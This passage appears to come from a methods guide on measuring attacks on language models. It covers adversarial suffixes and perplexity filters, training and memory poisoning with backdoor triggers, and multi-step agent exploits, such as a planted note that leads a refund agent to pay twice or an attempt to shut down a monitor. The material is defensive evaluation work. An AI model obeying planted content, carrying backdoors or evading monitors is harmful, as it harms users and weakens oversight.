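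The problem can be worse if the search uses a judge's verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested a version of GCG that does this and measured how often a separate judge, JailJudge, would score a harmful reply above a harmless one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 64% for ordinary GCG and 48% for the judge-guided version, compared with 50% for guessing. The search can favour suffixes that exploit a judge's mistakes, so the judge used for the final scoring should play no part in it.

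A judge can agree with human readers on most replies and still miss many successful attacks. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B, given the instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark, agreed with people on 98.65% of replies. Boreiko and colleagues tested the same model and instructions on 2,000 labelled replies and found that it missed 42% of successes and counted 3% of failures as successes. If only 2% of replies were successes, a judge with those error rates would still agree with people 96% of the time. New instructions reduced the misses to 6% but raised the false successes to 10%. A report should therefore include the judge's instructions along with its error rates.

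### Perplexity filtering

Because GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, a filter can search for improbable text. *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a passage. For n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

log(perplexity) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. The filter blocks a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. But a long prompt can hide a short suffix. If 180 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has one of 30,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 42. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately.

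In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold for their perplexity filters at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests without suffixes. The filters caught almost every GCG suffix on five models, but the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues called wrongly flagging this many instructions untenable if the system drops flagged prompts, but thought the filter could still select prompts for further checks.

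They also tried an adaptive attack that searched for low-perplexity suffixes, but it mostly failed. Boreiko and colleagues later had more success against their own filter, which scores pairs of adjacent tokens by how often they occur in a large body of text. With a threshold that passes 99.9% of ordinary text, the filter stopped almost all unmodified GCG attacks. When they limited GCG's search to replacement tokens that would pass the filter, its average ASR across ten models was 24%, compared with 28% without a filter. A stricter threshold worked better against their strongest attack on Llama 2 7B, holding its ASR to about 25%, but it would reject 5% of ordinary text.

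Fluent attacks may evade a perplexity filter without adapting to it. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) reports a median perplexity of 23 for its suffixes, against 29,885 for GCG's. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studied fluent adversarial documents planted for a model to retrieve. On a set of financial questions, the adversarial documents had an average perplexity of 11.4, against 20.1 for the genuine ones. A filter for high perplexity would remove genuine documents first, while a filter for low perplexity would penalise the most fluent genuine documents.

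The false alarms affect some users more than others. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have naturally high perplexity. Order numbers and other identifiers should cause the same problem, since nothing in the earlier text predicts their digits. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests and found that their filter rejected 0.3% in English, 29.0% in German and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Chinese. The filter measures only how common the wording is, so it would probably reject harmless Finnish requests about as often. A false-positive rate measured on English chat would miss these differences.

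### Suffix attacks on newer models

Direct GCG attacks now look weak on some open models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. With GPT-4o as the judge, the attack succeeded on 4.0% of standard harmful requests and 12.3% of requests for harmful code. Checking for refusal phrases was useless as a test of success because the model's reasoning rarely contained them. The search tried only about 20,000 candidates, less than a tenth of the budget in the original GCG work, so a larger search might succeed more often.

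A low ASR for GCG is also weak evidence that a model resists other suffix searches. On Llama 3.1 8B, Boreiko and colleagues measured an ASR of 10% for GCG and 97% for PRS, which combines a fixed template with a random search for the suffix. *Claudini* (2026) used automated research to find stronger search algorithms than existing ones. GCG is still useful for comparison with older results, but its ASR is no longer a good estimate of what the strongest suffix attack would achieve.

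Safety training can make a model more vulnerable to suffixes. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on readable attacks. The ASR of PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language, fell from 98% to 75%, but the ASR of the suffix attack GCG rose from 36% to 67%. Testing with PAIR alone would have missed this increase.

The best evidence here on closed models is that GCG's injections failed to transfer to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readable attacks worked better against GPT-5. TAP's reusable injections succeeded in only 4.7% of runs, but in 30% of cases at least one of four optimisation attempts produced a success. Both models now have successors. Poor results from transferred suffixes also don't show how well a model would resist a search that could query it directly.

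### How to record a suffix test

- Success event: a coherent reply that gives the attacker what the request asked for, according to a judge that played no part in the search and whose errors people have measured on replies to suffix attacks.
- Denominator: all requests the attacker tried, including those for which the search failed. Requests used in the search, new requests and other models each get a separate rate, with the number of suffixes and replies per request and the computing per success.
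- Benign control: ordinary prompts with the defence on and off, including code, web addresses, identifiers and every language the system serves. To isolate the suffix's effect, the evaluator also sends the harmful requests without a suffix, and with a random string of the same length, as many times as in the attack.
- Utility measure: the share of ordinary prompts that the system answers correctly with the defence on, next to the share without it.
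- False positive: a filter blocks a legitimate prompt, or the defended model refuses one, because its text is unusual.

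## Measuring data poisoning

Unlike a suffix attack, which only has to work when the attacker uses it, a backdoor also has to go unnoticed the rest of the time, because a developer who sees a model misbehave in ordinary tests will retrain or withdraw it. Evaluators therefore have to measure both how often the backdoor works when triggered and whether the model behaves normally without the trigger.

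### With and without the trigger

Four rates describe a backdoor:

- *Triggered ASR*: of all inputs that contain the trigger, the share on which the model does what the attacker wanted.
- *False-trigger rate*: of all inputs without the trigger, the share on which the model does it anyway.
- *Near-trigger accuracy*: of all inputs with a string that resembles the trigger, the share on which the model does not do it.
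- *Clean accuracy*: of all inputs without the trigger, the share that the model handles correctly.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to answer in German whenever a trigger appears. An evaluator tests one unpoisoned model and three poisoned ones, with these invented results:

| Model | Triggered ASR | False-trigger rate | Near-trigger accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
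| A | 95% | 0% | 97% | 89% |
| B | 96% | 1% | 30% | 89% |
| C | 97% | 94% | 5% | 4% |

Only model A has a well-hidden backdoor. Model C has the highest triggered ASR, but it answers almost everything in German, so the trigger adds only 3 points and anyone who tried the model would notice the fault. Model B does well on ordinary inputs but reacts to many strings that look like the trigger, so a tester could activate the backdoor by accident.

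Real training runs also produce a milder form of C's fault. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained small agents to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. In the main experiments, the backdoor fired on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. Further experiments varied the mix of training data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor fired on more than 2% of untriggered requests in 20 of the 27 models that learned it, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise.

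Clean accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a poisoning attack worked. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) poisoned LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that adapt an existing model to a task. Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% regardless of the number of poisoned examples, although 19 were enough for the attack to succeed about half the time.

Researchers also define clean accuracy in different ways. Souly and colleagues use the term for one minus the false-trigger rate, so a model that answered every question wrongly, but in English, would score 100% in a language-switching test. They therefore also ran ordinary capability tests, and the results show why a poisoned model should be compared with one trained in the same way without poison. Llama 3.1 8B scored 95% on a set of easy science questions before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller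 set of examples) and 75% after fine-tuning on data that included poison. But it scored only 50% after fine-tuning on the same number of examples without poison, so the poison did not cause the loss.

### Share or count

Researchers can report the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a number of documents or as a share of the training data. If success depends on the share, a larger training set helps protect the model. An attacker who needs 0.1% would have to plant 1,000 documents in a set of a million, but a million in a set of a billion. If success depends on the number, a larger training set does not protect the model in this way, and it gives the attacker more places to plant the same number of documents.

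Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this in October 2025. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. In these documents, ordinary text turned into random tokens after the trigger. They trained three models per setting and repeated the runs for the two smaller sizes with half and double the data, for 72 models in total.

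Each model continued 300 passages with and without the trigger, and the attack was scored by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 counted as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack still worked when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

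This score averages over all the passages, so it doesn't show for how many of them the model produced gibberish. The study's language-switching experiments do report a rate, the triggered ASR. The researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The triggered ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

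The same was true of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. In one model with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, triggered ASR was 96%, near-trigger accuracy was 93% and clean accuracy, by their definition, was 100%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language-switching backdoor passed 80% ASR with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three training-set sizes.

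The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is constant only if the rest of the training stays the same. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for an 80% attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 20 to 90, depending on how strongly each example adjusted the model. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the ASR to nearly zero.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a possible reason why a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough. It analyses how strong the trigger must be for a single artificial neuron when a share π of the data is poisoned. If the neuron can only reweight fixed features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can learn new features, the strength grows as π^(−1/4). Cutting the share by a factor of 10,000 would therefore require a trigger 10 times as strong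 if the neuron can learn features, compared with 100 times if it cannot. A language model is far more complicated than a single neuron, so this explanation is only suggestive.

### What gibberish cannot show

Anthropic explains that the researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training. A backdoor that removes refusals is harder to test at that stage, because a model that has not yet had safety training will continue a harmful text anyway. The 250-document result therefore does not show whether a backdoor survives later training, or whether 250 documents could teach a model something more complicated. In a small test by Souly and colleagues, 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the language-switching backdoor's ASR on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, though those examples targeted exactly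 the behaviour the attacker had planted.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then trained them on clean data to work as command-line agents. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued a command that would run the attacker's program.

The largest agent issued the command in 50.9% of attempts when poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. Its ASR at 32 attempts was 92.7%. The two rates were 1.8% and 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string in text attached to an unrelated task. If all prompts had been equally vulnerable, a 1.8% success rate per attempt would have given an ASR of about 44% at 32 attempts, so the successes again clustered on a few prompts.

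Hu and colleagues ran good controls for the rare string. Unpoisoned models never issued the command, and poisoned ones did so in at most 0.06% of attempts on the same tasks without the trigger. The evidence for the file path is weaker. Those prompts are requests to set up software, which often involves running a downloaded script, and Hu and colleagues report no rate for the same requests with a different company's name in the path. Testing those variants would measure near-trigger accuracy.

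With only 250 poisoned documents, the ASR was 0% in all five runs. With 2,500, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. This is compatible with the earlier study, because the behaviour is more complicated and had to survive further training. The documents also averaged 1,680 tokens in Souly and colleagues' study but about 200 in Hu and colleagues', so 2,500 of the newer documents contain roughly as much text as 250 of the older ones. Anthropic similarly notes that an attacker who could guarantee getting one page into the training data could simply make that page longer. Evaluators should therefore report the number of poisoned tokens as well as documents.

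Researchers should also train several models. With the file-path trigger at 0.1% poison, three 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting conditions had attack success rates (ASRs) between 24% and 84% at 32 attempts. Pallakonda and colleagues found a range of 23% to 99.7% across four runs with almost identical training loss. Testing one model on a thousand prompts therefore gives a precise ASR for that model, but is a poor guide to the ASR of another model trained the same way.

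Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tuning experiments that varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently. No model reached 90% ASR with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. So whether the model learned the backdoor depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, while the ratio of poisoned to clean examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden.

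An attacker on the open web also has to plant far more documents than will end up in the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many comments on public web pages would reach a training set. Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of simulated comments, and 5.5% of those passed the developer's filters. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if every page accepted the post. But the comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them contain much less poison than the 250 documents in the original experiment.

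Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one brand over another. This attack has no trigger, so the only useful control is an unpoisoned model. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, their largest model preferred the attacker's brand in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for the unpoisoned version. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 19 points to under 3.

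### Poisoned documents and memories

An attacker can also poison what a model reads after training. Many systems search a collection of documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and many agents save notes for later sessions. Poisoned text in such a store affects the model only when a query retrieves it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that PoisonedRAG, an early attack, achieved an ASR above 90% with five planted passages per question. One of the test collections holds 2,681,468 passages, according to *Divide and Doubt* (2026), so five are about 0.0002% of it. But the system read only the five best matches for each question, and the planted passages could fill all five places.

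AgentPoison (2024) applied poisoning to agents' memory, assuming that the attacker could write directly to the memory or document store. The memory-defence paper *MIND* (2026) contrasts it with MINJA, a later attack in which ordinary messages lead the agent itself to save the attacker's text. The original MINJA paper reported that over 95% of injections succeeded and that the ASR was above 70% on most datasets, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that these tests used largely idealised conditions.

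A memory attack succeeds only if the agent saves the poison, a later query fetches it, and the agent then acts on it. If the agent saves the poison in 90% of attempts, 30% of later queries fetch the saved poison, and the agent acts on it in 60% of those cases, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 16%. A paper could report 90%, 60% or 16% as its "attack success rate" (ASR). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) uses the term for the rate at which the agent saves the poison. *MIND* gives separate rates for retrieval and for influence after retrieval, but its end-to-end ASR counts every wrong final answer, including mistakes the agent would have made without the attack.

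To measure whether a model resists poisoned data, an evaluator should count only the queries that retrieve it. Estimating the risk to users also requires the share of all queries that retrieve it, which depends heavily on the topic. In one set of tests in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the end-to-end success rate was between 41.0% and 73.9% for queries related to the attacker's goal, and at most 1% for unrelated ones. If 5% of a user's queries were related, and the attack succeeded on 60% of those and 0.5% of the rest, the overall success rate would be about 3.5%.

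Testing agents with empty memories makes poisoning look stronger than it would be in use. When *MemoryDojo* (2026) filled agents' memories with ordinary conversations first, the agents still saved the poison about as often, but it had less effect because more memories competed for retrieval. The poison also made three of the five memory systems worse at recalling those ordinary conversations. Measuring only task completion would have missed this damage, because the agents completed their tasks about as well as before.

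Replies are hard to score when they mention a false claim in order to reject it. *GuardRAG* (2026), which presents a filter for retrieved documents, counts any reply that contains the attacker's answer as a successful attack. *Architecture Matters* (2026) also requires that the reply not give the correct answer, so a reply that quotes the attacker's answer and corrects it does not count.

A defence can itself introduce the attacker's answer. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions on clean and poisoned stores, with and without each defence. Existing defences prevented some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in other cases. Comparing only the overall ASR before and after would hide these new failures, because the prevented attacks offset them. The ranking of the defences also changed with the definition of success.

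### Filtering before training

A developer can try to filter out poisoned documents before training. Suppose a billion documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 90% of the poison with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It discards 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only about one in 4,400 discarded documents is poisoned. Precision is usually low when the target is very rare.

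Losing 0.1% of the data would hardly matter if the filter discarded clean documents at random. But a filter that looks for unusual text could remove much of the material in a less common language. The perplexity filter that rejected most Finnish requests would do this. Recovering the clean documents by hand would be impractical, because checking a million documents at one minute each would take one person about eight working years.

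The filter in this example leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in the gibberish experiment, but an attacker who planted 2,500 would still get 250 through. If a filter catches a fraction TPR of the poisoned documents, an attacker must plant 1 / (1 − TPR) times as many to get the same number through, which is 10 times as many at 90% and 100 times at 99%. This assumes that the attacker cannot test documents against the filter first and plant only those that pass.

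Existing filters fall well short of the one in the example. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for image-and-text data, caught an average of 98.4% of poison across 19 attacks, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%. At those rates, it would remove 246 of the 250 poisoned items in the example, along with 54 million clean ones. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried several filters on a much easier mix of 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones, and most configurations found no poison.

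Ordinary quality filters can look effective when only their effect on poisoned text is measured. In the study by Graf and colleagues, these filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned comments that had survived text extraction, but also 92.8% of natural comments. A filter can even keep a larger share of poisoned text than of ordinary text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested a widely used quality filter on Poison Fountain, a supply of deliberately corrupted text. The filter rated 42.6% of it good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

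### Finding a backdoor after training

After training, the developer judges one model instead of a billion documents. A true positive is a backdoored model that the test flags, and a false positive is a clean model that it flags. Collections of test models are small and contain a much higher share of backdoored models than a developer would normally encounter. In one experiment in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), each type of model had ten poisoned and ten clean examples. Even if a detector flagged none of ten clean models, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

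A detector can be useful without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. This result is a success if the aim is to warn a developer, but not if the aim is to reproduce the misbehaviour. A backdoor with high near-trigger accuracy is harder to find by guessing because close guesses produce no visible reaction.

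Pallakonda and colleagues found a way to detect their backdoor without knowing the trigger, by running the models on ordinary requests at a very high temperature. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models made the malicious tool call on 2% to 4% of requests, while a model trained without poisoned data never made it in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, about 150 requests give a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. But the researchers already knew which call to look for, and a developer who didn't would need another way to recognise it.

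### How to record a poisoning test

- Success event: the model does what the attacker wanted on a triggered input, after all the training it would normally receive before release. For a poisoned store, the system gives the attacker's answer instead of the correct one, or takes the attacker's action.
- Denominator: all triggered inputs, with the number of attempts at each and a separate result for every trained model. The record also gives the number of poisoned documents, their tokens and their share of the data. For a poisoned store, the denominator is the queries that fetch the poisoned item, next to the share of all queries that do.
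- Benign control: the same inputs without the trigger and with near-triggers, plus a model trained in the same way without poison. For a poisoned store, the same queries on a store with ordinary contents and no poison.
- Utility measure: clean accuracy, next to the accuracy of the unpoisoned model on the same inputs. For a memory, this includes how well the agent recalls ordinary entries.
- False positive: a data filter discards a clean document, a retrieval filter withholds one, or a test for backdoors flags a clean model. The false-trigger rate is a separate entry, because it describes the backdoor and not the detector.

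## Measuring multi-step exploitation of agents

An attack on an agent may do no harm until the agent has taken several more actions. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles refunds for a shop. The agent has two refunds to issue, and its records show that the shop has already refunded a third order. The response to the first refund contains a planted note saying that the third order's refund bounced. The agent checks the order, amount and payee against genuine records, finds that they match, and pays $3,612.59 again. It then files an otherwise complete report that lists the payment as a correction.

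Scoring each prompt with a single yes or no can't capture this attack. The user's request was harmless, and the agent never wrote anything it should have refused. Each action also looks acceptable on its own, since issuing refunds was the agent's job and checking the records was sensible. Only someone who knows where the claim about the bounced refund came from can see the harm.

### Steps, stages and runs

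A *step* is one action by the agent, such as a tool call. A *stage* is a group of steps that gives the attacker something they need next, such as a false entry in the agent's memory. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) uses stages to compare real incidents and demonstrations. The earliest attacks, in 2023, went through two or three stages, while two of the twelve incidents it documents from 2024 went through five.

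Suppose an attacker wants an agent to save a false instruction, then copy a customer file to a shared folder, and then email the link to a stranger. An evaluator makes 100 runs, with these invented results:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Runs in which it succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the instruction | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Copy the file | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Email the link | 40 | 30 | 75% |

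The attack success rate (ASR) per run is 30%. Pooling all the stages gives 150 successes out of 220, or 68%, which describes neither the whole attack nor any one stage.

In 10 runs, the agent copied the file but did not email the link. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful only if the agent fully achieves the attacker's goal, which gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 30% here. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate phone apps, also counts partial execution, because an agent that takes a critical action towards the harm has already departed from the user's intent. If copying the file is such an action, the ASR is 40%. Both rules are reasonable, but the rates they produce can't be compared with each other.

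The timing of an alert also matters. Suppose a monitor raises an alert in 20 of the 30 successful runs, but only after the email has been sent. Counting those runs as defended would reduce the ASR from 30% to 10%, although the stranger received the link in all 30. A late alert may still help the operator limit the damage, so it belongs in a separate count.

Agents can also refuse too late. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with two popular toolkits, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK, frequently made the harmful tool calls first and refused afterwards. They suspect that these agents send several calls at once without considering the consequences of each. A judge that read only the final reply would record a refusal and miss the harmful calls.

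### ARGUS as a worked example

Kashyap and colleagues tested ARGUS, the kernel-level defence described earlier, on their own benchmark, ORBIT. It has 126 attack scenarios in nine groups and 43 benign tasks, and the agent runs real commands on a real system. Each successful attack leaves a trace, such as a marker file or a particular network request. After the run, a program checks for that trace, regardless of what ARGUS reported. An attack that ARGUS detected too late to stop therefore counts as successful.

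Kashyap and colleagues ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if it worked in any run, so their ASR is an ASR at k = 5. They counted a benign run as a false positive if ARGUS raised at least one alert during it, however many operations ARGUS classified correctly.

The table covers 111 scenarios and leaves out the group in which the attacker tries to shut ARGUS down. The published success rates for that group are the shares of attempts that ARGUS failed to detect, although no attempt disabled it. The published average for GPT-5.1 with ARGUS, 38.9%, includes this group, while the other averages do not. Without the group, it is 44.1%.

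| Model | ASR without ARGUS | ASR with ARGUS | Benign runs with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 44.1% | 0 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 2 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 12 of 43 |

ARGUS worked best against attacks that required unusual activity at the operating-system level. On GPT-5.1 it stopped all 15 attacks that ran the attacker's commands, but only 3 of 15 that used planted search results to leak data, because ordinary tasks also involve searches and web requests. Six scenarios tested ARGUS's rules for authorising connections. In these, ARGUS reduced the number of successful attacks only on Opus 4.7, though six scenarios are too few for a firm conclusion.

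The false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 28% across agents with the same defence and benign tasks, so it depends on the agent as well as the defence. Zero alerts in 43 runs are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Agents with ARGUS completed the user's task in 97% to 98% of attacked runs, almost as often as agents without it. This supports the design, which stops the offending process and lets the agent continue. But the figure comes from attacked runs, so it doesn't measure how the 12 false alarms on GLM-5.2 would affect ordinary use.

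Kashyap and colleagues also tested CaMeL, the system that plans an agent's actions before reading untrusted text. On GPT-5.1, CaMeL resisted the attack in 69 of the 126 scenarios and ARGUS in 77, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent completed 77.0% of user tasks with CaMeL and 98.2% with ARGUS, a much clearer difference.

### Benchmarks that score chains

Two benchmarks from 2025 helped move testing from replies to actions. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentHarm gives an agent openly malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud or harassment, and checks whether it refuses or completes them. Ma and colleagues note that Agent Security Bench covers ten application scenarios, but its tasks take only one step on average.

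Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built *AgentDyn*, a benchmark with longer tasks than AgentDojo's. They report that its 60 user tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. The tasks combine with 28 attacker goals to make 560 cases. Every task requires the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds, and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to plan as it goes.

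These longer tasks showed losses in utility that shorter ones had not. With no defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of benign tasks, and attacks succeeded in 37.8% of cases. With CaMeL, both rates were zero. DRIFT, which also plans first but can revise its plan, reduced the ASR to 0.8% and benign utility to 30.0%. With the filter PromptGuard 2, benign utility was 60.0%, but utility under attack was only 20.8%, because the filter discards the whole tool result when it finds an injection. All the attacks used one fixed template, so these low success rates don't show how well the defences would work against an adaptive attacker.

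DTap, the platform that Chen and colleagues built, is much larger. It simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Its benchmark has 2,806 benign tasks, 1,998 attacks through content or tools, and 1,878 attacks in which the user is the attacker. A program checks the final state of the services to see whether the attack worked. The table shows six of the eight agents tested:

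| Agent and model | ASR, indirect attacks | ASR, attacks by the user | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

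GPT-5.2 was less vulnerable in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's toolkit, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the software around a model matters a great deal. However, they kept only attacks that worked on a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's toolkit. These attacks may transfer best to similar agents, which could explain part of the difference. Because of this selection, the attack success rates also don't estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

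Other researchers have tested chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this from hijacking, in which the attacker pushes the agent to carry out the malicious task directly. Li, He and colleagues built 483 chains of two to six calls in which only the last call does harm. The average ASR across eight agents was 91.2%. However, each test began with an invented history in which the earlier calls had already happened, and the attacker then had up to three messages to get the agent to make the last one. The 91.2% is therefore the success rate of the final stage, for an attacker who can fake the history or has already completed the earlier stages. In a harder test with real tools, where the attacker could not see the files and data in advance, the ASR on GPT-4.1 was 35.5% with prepared chains and 12.5% without them.

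A defence prompt that told the agent to weigh harms and benefits reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6% after the attacker's first message, but only from 93.4% to 86.7% after the third. A report on a multi-turn attack should therefore state the number of turns as well as the number of runs.

Liu and colleagues score individual actions. They collected 479 successful attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and paired each with a benign run of the same task. People labelled the 3,112 actions that could have a lasting or external effect, and marked 1,140 as advancing an attack. An *auditor*, a program that reviews each action before it happens, has to block these harmful actions and allow the rest, including the legitimate actions within attacked runs. Their auditor blocked 86% of the harmful actions, but it also blocked 6.0% of the others on Claude Code and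 7.7% on Codex.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports results for the newest models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells security services for AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable. The reported attack success rates range from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, with 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. Every rate is a multiple of 1/210, which would fit 42 scenarios run five times each. The interval for Fable 5.2, plus or minus 4.2 points, is about what 210 independent runs would give. If the repeats of each scenario always had the same outcome, the interval would be about plus or minus 9 points. In either case, the difference between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance.

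### How errors add up over a run

A monitor that rarely makes a mistake on one action can still interrupt many runs. Suppose it wrongly blocks each benign tool call with probability f, independently of the others. A benign run of n calls passes untouched with probability

(1 − f)^n

If f is 1%, only 60.5% of 50-call runs pass untouched. To interrupt at most a share F of benign runs, the monitor needs a rate per call of

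f = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

For a limit of 5% of runs and 50 calls per run, that is about 0.1% per call.

False alarms are rarely independent, though. ARGUS raised an alert in all five benign runs of GLM-5.2's web tasks, but in none of the 20 benign runs in four other groups. Suppose a monitor blocks 10% of calls in one task out of ten, because those tasks use a tool that triggers false alarms, and never blocks a call in the others. The average is still 1% per call, but about 90% of 50-call runs finish without a block. At that average, false alarms could interrupt as few as 1% of 50-call runs, if they hit every call in those runs, or as many as 50%, if no run has more than one. The upper limit is n × f, the number of calls times the false-alarm rate per call, so a rate of 0.1% can interrupt at most 5% of 50-call runs.

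One wrong decision can also lead to others. Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent, which updates an agent's permissions as it works, accumulated errors over long tasks until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

The results from Liu and colleagues show that false blocks compound even over short runs. The auditor's published false-block rates were 6.0% per action on Claude Code and 7.7% on Codex, and benign runs averaged 2.6 and 3.7 reviewed actions, respectively. If false blocks were independent and as common in benign runs as overall, the auditor would interrupt about 15% of benign runs on Claude Code and 25% on Codex.

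When an attack needs every stage to succeed, each added stage makes it less likely to work. If each of m stages succeeds independently with probability s, the whole attack succeeds with probability s^m. A five-stage attack therefore succeeds 59% of the time if s is 90%, but 17% of the time if s is 70%. A defence that makes each stage only somewhat harder can prevent most complete attacks.

This calculation can also be badly wrong. An agent misled by a planted note at the first stage will probably still be misled by it at the fifth. If each of five stages would work in 90% of runs, the overall rate could be as high as 90%, if the same tenth of runs fails at every stage, or as low as 50%, if each stage fails in a different tenth. Retries also raise the overall rate. Five independent stages that each succeed half the time give an overall rate of 3%, but with three independent tries at each stage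 it is 51%. An evaluator can avoid assuming independence by dividing the successes at each stage by the number of runs that reached it, as in the table of invented results. The product of these rates is always the overall rate per run: 80% × 50% × 75% = 30%.

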